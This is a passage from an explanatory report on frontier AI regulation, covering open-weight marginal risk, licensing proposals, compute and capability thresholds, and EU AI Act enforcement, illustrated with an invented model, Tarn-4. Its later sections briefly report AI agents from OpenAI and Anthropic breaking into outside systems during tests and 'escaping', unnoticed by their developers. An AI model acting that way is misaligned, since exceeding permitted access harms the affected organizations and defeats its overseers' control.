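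The argument about power has limits. Widder, West and Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that publishing a model does little to break up the industry, because a handful of companies still own the data centers needed to train the next one. Meta could also stop publishing its models at any time. But people who already have the weights can keep using them, so the permanence that worries the senators also protects users from the company.

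### How much danger does an open model add?

Criminals wrote fraudulent letters long before LLaMA, so the senators' example says little about marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), proposed a way to estimate the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. It has six steps. Suppose Tarn wants to publish the weights of Tarn-4:

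1. **Identify the threat.** "Bioterrorism" is too vague. Tarn might consider a small group with some laboratory training that wants to grow a known virus.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Tarn works out how far this group would get with textbooks, the internet and AI models that are already available.
3. **List the existing defenses.** Companies that make DNA to order may refuse suspicious requests, for example, and the police may notice the group.
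4. **Look for evidence of extra risk.** Tarn could give one set of volunteers the model and another set only a search engine, then compare how well they do on harmless versions of the same tasks.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself against the extra risk.** If DNA companies could improve their checks within a month, the danger from publication would be smaller.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Readers can then see which guesses the conclusion depends on.

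Kapoor and his co-authors applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. Most of the studies had skipped several steps, so they could not show how much danger open models added. The researchers then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models at the time to be low for software that finds security flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made them much easier to produce and nobody had a good defense.

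One weakness of the approach is that the baseline moves. If Tarn compares its model with the best one already published, and the next developer compares its own with Tarn's, every release can look harmless. Ten releases that each raised the chance of an attack by 10 percent would together multiply it by 2.6. Regulators could avoid this by comparing new models with what people could do on a fixed date. But people would still dispute who bears the burden of proof, because the marginal risk of a model nobody has studied is unknown rather than low.

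In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, used similar reasoning in a report on open weights for President Biden. It advised him not to restrict them for the time being, because the evidence didn't justify it. It recommended that the government instead collect and assess evidence on new models, and be ready to impose restrictions if the risks grew. This approach avoids banning models without evidence. But if officials find evidence of danger only after a model's weights are published, they can restrict later models but not that one.

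Officials may get some warning, because dangerous abilities usually appear in closed models first. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the best open models had matched the scores of the best closed ones after 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, using a broader index, it put the average delay at about three months. The gap had not closed by September 2026, when Xiaomi, a Chinese company, reported that its best open model scored 46.3 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the leading closed model scored 58. Points on an index don't convert neatly into months, and developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Still, if officials found a dangerous ability in a hosted model, they probably could not count on more than a year before somebody published the weights of a similar one.

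### The call for licensing

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than any model the public had used. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the first of more than 30,000 people to sign.

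No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one. Musk himself had registered a new AI company that month. A developer that paused alone would have fallen behind the others, which is a common argument for making such rules by law.

Altman made a different proposal to a Senate subcommittee on May 16. He said he would create a federal agency to license AI projects above a certain level of ability, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The agency could also revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. His written testimony was less definite, suggesting "licensing or registration." A developer that only has to register a model can release it after telling the government that it exists.

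Altman wanted to limit the system to the most powerful models. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do to one based on computing power (The Washington Times, 2023), although an agency can measure computing power much more easily. He also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such models, including his own (GeekWire, 2023).

The other two witnesses had different ideas, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. This would suit a model that helps a bank decide who gets a loan, because the bank can follow the rules, but it would do little about Tarn-4, because a terrorist would ignore them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted independent scientists to evaluate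 models before their release, in something like a clinical trial, because he doubted that the public should trust companies with so much money at stake.

Hawley soon included licenses for developers of generative AI in his own principles for legislation (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*). On September 8 he and Blumenthal announced a joint framework with a licensing system run by an independent oversight body (Inside Global Tech, 2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but Congress never passed a law based on the framework.

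### Three building blocks

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, was the most detailed early plan. The group included researchers from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they did not all agree with every recommendation. The paper gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers don't know how to reliably stop a model from using them. The abilities can also spread quickly once someone publishes, steals or reproduces the model.

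The plan to deal with these problems has three building blocks:

1. **Safety standards.** Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society would agree on what a developer must do. The authors suggested that developers assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, decide how to release it on the basis of the results, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.
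2. **Registration and reporting.** Developers would tell regulators what they are training and what their tests have found, so that officials know enough to write and update the rules.
3. **Compliance.** The mildest option is for companies to police themselves or seek voluntary certificates. A government could also let a regulator investigate and fine companies that break the standards. The strictest option is a license, which a developer might need before releasing a frontier model or even before training one.

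The blocks depend on one another. Without standards, an official deciding on a license for Tarn would have nothing to compare Tarn's evidence with. Without reporting, the official might not know that Tarn-4 existed. A government could build the first two blocks and stop there, which is roughly what the Biden administration tried to do.

### The objections to a licensing agency

AIwire (2023) reported both applause and disdain for Altman's proposal. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen accused AI executives of seeking a cartel of government-approved companies, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen had an interest in the matter because his firm invests in AI start-ups, but the economic argument is sound. If a license application cost $20 million, it would take 1 percent of Tarn's annual revenue but half that of a start-up earning $40 million.

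A high threshold exempts the start-up until it builds a model as powerful as Tarn-4, which is when it would begin to compete with Tarn. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the tests. Open-weight developers would also have to give up open release to get a license that requires them to watch for misuse or withdraw a faulty model. Large companies might also gain influence over the regulator, but the evidence on regulatory capture comes mostly from other industries.

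The second objection is that officials would not know how to make licensing decisions. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued in May 2023 that the licensing proposal was not ready. Even supporters of licensing saw that much was missing, and CSET noted that the government would first have to define the system's key elements.

Guha and colleagues developed the objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that such rules may fail to reduce the risk they are meant to address, or may reduce one risk while worsening another. A licensing agency would need a standard for a safe model and staff who could apply it, and in 2024 the US government had neither. Without experts, an agency may reject too many models because it cannot tell which are dangerous, or approve whatever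 developers submit. It could borrow experts from the companies, but then it would depend on them as the FAA depended on Boeing.

This argument is stronger against starting with licenses than against ever having them. The Atomic Energy Commission developed its safety standards partly by reviewing reactor applications. The reporting that Anderljung and colleagues proposed would let an agency learn about models before it had the power to refuse a license.

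### Executive Order 14110

President Biden created a reporting duty without a new law on October 30, 2023. He issued Executive Order 14110 under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. The duty applied to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, which no known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Such thresholds were disputed from the start.

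A developer above the line had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that work from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

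Biden's order would have covered Tarn-4, which was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Tarn would have had to report that its testers had obtained expert-level help with a biological weapon, which is more than SB 53's incident reporting requires. But the order gave officials no power to stop the release. Critics also complained that Biden was stretching a Korean War law, written to keep the army supplied, to cover commercial software.

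In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's order the same day. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump could end it without a vote in Congress because Biden had created it by executive order. On January 23 Trump ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI.

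### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI's record on regulation was already mixed in 2023. A month after Altman's testimony, Time published documents showing the company had lobbied the European Union in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, saying such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government.

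Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman replied that it would be "disastrous." According to Fortune (2025), he still wanted "sensible regulation," but only if it "does not slow us down," a condition a license would fail because it slows companies down by design.

Altman could say that the two answers are compatible, because in 2023 he proposed licenses only for models above a threshold, while Cruz asked about a heavy-handed system. But this time he did not suggest a lighter form of licensing, and he spoke mainly about staying ahead of China. Circumstances had also changed since 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a strong open-weight model in January, the new administration was hostile to AI regulation, and OpenAI was a much larger business with more to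 lose from a delay.

None of this shows which answer was right. Critics suspected in 2023 that Altman wanted licenses to keep out competitors, and in 2025 that he opposed them to make money faster. Either suspicion could be correct, but his motives don't affect whether an agency can recognize a dangerous model.

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This was a clear break with the voluntary arrangement it had sought in March 2025, but not necessarily a return to the agency that Altman described in 2023. A mandatory rule can require Tarn to test its model, report the results and hire an auditor, but still let Tarn decide whether to release the model.

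## How the legal thresholds are drawn

A mandatory rule has to specify which models and companies it covers. Legislators use five kinds of trigger: the computing power used to train the model, what the model can do in tests, the size of the company, the amount of harm the model could cause, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most laws combine several. Typically, computing power and company size determine who has to comply, and the amount of potential harm determines which dangers they have to assess.

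### Counting operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one.

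Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25*

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This model's training took almost four times that many, but less than 40 percent of the usual American threshold of 10^26.

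Calculating from chip hours gives a similar answer. Meta reported about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second but achieves roughly 40 percent of that in practice, which gives a total of about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by about 16 percent, which would matter only for a model very close to a threshold.

Training Tarn-4, the imaginary model with a leaky filter, took 3 × 10^26 operations. The formula gives that figure for a model with, for example, one trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then *N* counts only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold.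 DeepSeek built R1, the open-weight model that unsettled American developers in January 2025, on DeepSeek-V3.

### How better methods get around a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. At exactly threefold, the compute needed after *t* years to match a model that took *C₀* operations is

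*C = C₀ / 3^t*

A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would therefore take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then a developer could match today's model while staying below even the European threshold. But Ho and colleagues thought the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, and at 14 months the figure after three years would be 1.7 × 10^25, which is still above the European threshold.

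The largest developers keep increasing their compute, so a fixed compute threshold still covers their newest models, but it misses companies that reach the same abilities two or three years later with less compute.

**Reinforcement learning** makes training compute harder to count. The model attempts tasks such as math problems, and software adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. A developer can continue this for months after the original training run. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add this compute to the total, so a model that started at 8 × 10^25 operations reaches the American threshold when its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. But much of that compute goes into generating the attempts, and the FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether those operations count. The preamble to the EU's act says that compute used to generate synthetic training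 data counts.

These later stages can also make compute a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Reinforcement learning was improving OpenAI's models more than a larger initial run could have.

**Compute used at run time** does not count toward the thresholds. Many models give better answers when they work on a question for longer. In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on one test, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot limit how much computing power others use to run it.

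**Distillation** means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose Tarn has Tarn-4 write 2 trillion tokens of examples and uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations, less than an eight-hundredth of what Tarn-4 took. Even if Tarn also had to count the 4 × 10^24 operations Tarn-4 used to write the examples, the total would be less than half the European threshold. The small model would be worse than Tarn-4 at most things, but it could still be good at the one skill that worries officials.

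New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the computing for Tarn's small model would cost about $500,000, so the clause would not have covered it.

### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Outsiders can check that figure against the chips the developer has. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At 40 percent efficiency, such a cluster would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations.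 A compute threshold also exempts thousands of small developers without testing their models. Heim and Koessler think regulators should then look more closely at the models above the threshold, and should not use compute alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to base policy on. One of her examples is that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger open model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the formula, the newer model took about a fifth of the compute. If governments use compute anyway, she recommends that they adjust the threshold as the field changes and combine it with other measures.

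Her example compares models from different years. Compute is a better guide among models trained at the same time with similar methods. So her evidence is stronger against a threshold that stays fixed for a decade than against using compute to decide which of this year's models to examine.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkaran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models using more than 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 using more than 10^26. Whether that is too many depends on the law's purpose. A model above the threshold in 2028 will probably be at least as capable as one above it today. If today's models are dangerous enough to regulate, those will be too, unless society has better defenses by then.

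A law could instead draw a relative line, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, with little growth. A regulator could manage that number more easily. But if a rival completed a much larger training run, Tarn-4 could drop out of the category even though it would be just as much help to someone making a virus. A developer planning a long training run also could not be sure whether the law would apply at the end of it.

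### Testing what the model can do

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well models carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The order doesn't mention training compute. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

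A test like this remains effective as training becomes more efficient, because a distilled model that hacks as well as the model it learned from gets the same score. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold.

The same secrecy makes the result difficult to dispute. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate," and the order sets no deadline for a response. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concludes that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation. This is tolerable while the scheme is voluntary, but a binding rule with an unpublished threshold would be open to a constitutional challenge for vagueness. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers to start assessing their own models'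 cyber abilities now, though developers would have to do so without knowing the threshold.

The order would probably miss Tarn-4, because that model's dangerous skill is in biology. It could also cover a model used mainly by companies looking for flaws in their own software, since attackers and defenders need the same skill. Any capability test needs a working model, so officials cannot use one to decide in advance which training runs to watch. A low score may also only mean that the testers did not find the right way to prompt the model.

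The EU uses compute and capability together. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include test results, the size of the training data and the number of users. The Commission could designate Tarn's distilled model this way, but only after somebody had noticed what the model could do.

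### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Many of the dangers depend on the company as a whole: how it guards its weights, what it does with unreleased models, and whether managers listen to staff who report problems. A spending test also would not need to change when developers change how they train models. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model, which becomes more likely as training gets cheaper.

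American lawmakers have mostly combined the two approaches, as SB 53 does with its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Utah's HB 286, which failed in the state senate in 2026, had the same two figures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). So did the first federal version, the June 2026 draft from Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It defines large developers by revenue above $500 million, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

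By July the two representatives had changed the test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations for a frontier model but adds two tiers of company, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates:

- A **large** frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A **very large** one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

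A company has to meet both the spending and revenue conditions. The spending test excludes a big retailer that once trained a frontier model but does little AI work. The revenue test also excludes a laboratory that has spent $12 billion but has nothing to sell. When Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company like that could have one of the most dangerous models in the world and stay in the lowest tier, exempt from the outside audits that apply to larger developers.

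Tarn's revenue is $2 billion a year, so it would be about $6 billion over three years. If Tarn had spent $8 billion on AI in that time, it would be large but not very large. Under SB 53, it is already in the top tier.

The FRONTIER Act may also apply later in a training run than its sponsors intend. It covers a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer halfway through its first such run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. SB 53 avoids this problem by also covering a developer that intends to use that many operations.

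The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system, sets both of its thresholds in dollars. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the computing used to train the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, the act could not cover a new model in the year of its launch, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. The act also applies only to systems that companies offer to others. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the agent used an unreleased model in an internal test, so the act might not have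 covered the breach.

A threshold set in dollars allows more computation as chips get cheaper. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than the usual American threshold. If the price of an operation fell by 30 percent a year, the same money would buy about 2 × 10^26 after three years. Each operation would also achieve more by then, so the models allowed under a fixed dollar threshold would become more capable faster than those allowed under a fixed number of operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the department would update the definitions every year, so it could correct for this.

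### How much harm counts

The FRONTIER Act copies SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk, under which a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. It adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon a model might help with. It also excludes losses in share value, so a market crash caused by a trading program would not meet the property test through the fall in share prices alone.

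The words "single incident" leave out harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model to steal $100,000 from each of 20,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 20,000 separate incidents. But a failure that spreads through computer networks could reach a billion dollars fairly easily. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost the largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, though most of this was lost business, which may not count as property damage.

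Both laws exclude information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model." Tarn therefore could not excuse a virus recipe by showing that an older chatbot also provides it. Another clause of the FRONTIER Act partly undoes this, because it covers only weapons help that "is not publicly available" and doesn't rule out other models as a public source. If somebody had published the weights of a model with the same skill, Tarn could argue that the help was publicly available. Congress could settle the point by adding "other than from a foundation model" to that clause.

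The Kill Switch Act's shutdown power, by contrast, would apply after an incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Officials would not have to predict harm, and the lower figures would let them act sooner, though the first disaster would already have happened.

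### How much risk is acceptable

SB 53 requires Tarn to write down the level of risk at which it will take precautions, but lets Tarn choose the level. The FRONTIER Act sets its own standard, under which a developer's safety measures are adequate if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the government, would use this standard to assess the largest developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

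The bill does not set a period for comparing benefits with risks, and the result can depend on the period chosen. In the earlier invented example, Tarn-4 saves 2,000 lives a year and carries an expected loss of 2,000 lives from a pandemic. The benefits equal the expected loss after one year, and the model passes comfortably if the comparison covers three years. If a pandemic were ten times as likely, the benefits would take ten years to equal the expected loss.

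The test also counts benefits more broadly than risks. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm that people could do with public information, but an assessor need not leave out benefits that people could get from an older model. Tarn could count all the software its customers write with Tarn-4 as a benefit, even if last year's model would have written most of it. And because the test weighs total benefits against total risks, it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. People who accept Sven Ove Hansson's view that those exposed to a risk must themselves gain from it would object.

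For emergencies, the bill replaces this weighing with a test of "imminent catastrophic risk," defined as a "present or impending" one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses such a risk, whatever its benefits. But a catastrophic risk is only a chance of disaster, so a model that poses one today arguably poses a "present" risk, even if the disaster is years away. A court would probably expect more urgency, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing.

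### The figures side by side

The table also includes SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. New York amended the RAISE Act after passing it and adopted most of California's definitions. The FRONTIER Act figures come from the July text. Trahan was reworking that text in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

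| Law, order or bill | Training compute, in operations | Company test | Harm figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, open to challenge | None | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | None for this rule | None |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | More than 10^26; 10^23 for biology models | None | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26, costing over $100 million | None | Mass casualties or $500 million |
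| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Trump's June 2026 order (voluntary) | None; classified cyber test | None | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (pending) | More than 10^26 | None | None |
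| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Over $100 million of computing | At least $500 million from the system in the previous year | 10 deaths or $100 million, after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10^26 | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending over three years | More than 50 people or $1 billion |

Most of the American bills took their threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. The threshold at first separated the next generation of models from existing ones, and it has never been an estimate of the point at which models become dangerous.

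All of these thresholds will become outdated, so it matters who can change them. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold. In California, a state agency must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

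The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them, with a review at least every two years. This protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand its authority, and it would help if the number of covered models grew as fast as Kumar and Manning expect. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency." Those advances make smaller training runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If Tarn's distilled model turned out to be as good at designing viruses as Tarn-4, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the act, and Congress would have to pass another law.

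## Release rules in the European Union and Asia, 2023–2026

Developers do not need permission to release even the most powerful AI models in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess the dangers and keep officials informed, and the European Commission can intervene if it finds a problem. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the assessment mainly covers what the chatbot says, especially about politics. South Korea's law is lighter than the EU's, and the United Kingdom has no law for frontier models.

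### What Tarn would have to do in Europe

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Tarn-4, the imaginary model with the leaky filter, is far above that threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires Tarn to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, from the Act's preamble, notes that developers reserve computing power well in advance, so Tarn would probably have to notify before training began. Tarn would have to submit any argument that its model posed no systemic risk with the notification. The Act imposes no waiting period after notification, and Tarn can release the model without a reply.

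The main duties are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Tarn must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay," and protect the model and the computers that hold it from cyberattack. Publishing the weights would not exempt Tarn from any of these duties. But the article doesn't specify how small the remaining risk has to be.

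A code of practice, published on July 10, 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

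A company that signs the safety chapter promises to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and not to release a model that exceeds it. It must normally bring in independent evaluators. It must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model's risks by the day of release or, in some cases, up to 15 working days later. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten for a death.

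If Tarn signed the code, it would have to justify releasing Tarn-4 behind a filter that its own testers had bypassed, though it would still judge for itself whether the release met a standard it had written. If it didn't sign, it would have to show the Commission that it met its duties by other adequate means. Signing does not prove that a company complies with the Act, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on whether they follow the code.

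### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents from Tarn. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets evaluators ask for the weights, the source code and any access that Tarn's own staff have. The evaluators can also make Tarn switch off logs that would reveal what they tested.

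If the Commission finds a problem, it can request a fix or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company that ignores such a request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Tarn could be fined up to $60 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

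The new regulation also gives the Commission something close to a power to block a release. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. It must identify a rule in the Act that the company appears to have broken, but a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, is enough. Tarn doesn't need prior approval, so it may go ahead unless the Commission acts. Tarn might also challenge an order in court. The regulation is based on articles about evaluations and fines, and a judge could decide that they don't authorize a temporary ban.

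The AI Office may learn that Tarn-4 exists months before its release, but it may not receive the full risk report until the day of release. Officials could still suspend hosted access after reading the report, but they would be too late to stop an open-weight release.

The EU bans some AI systems outright. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited the sale and use of systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of revenue, more than twice the maximum for a frontier developer. Such a ban is simpler to write than a rule for Tarn-4, because the banned systems are defined by their harmful purpose, while Tarn-4 has many good uses and one terrible one.

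### The first four months of enforcement

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

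By then OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organizations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office considered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

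On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty is of little use in that case, because a company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed.

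On December 4, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information. It had announced no fine or recall of a general-purpose model.

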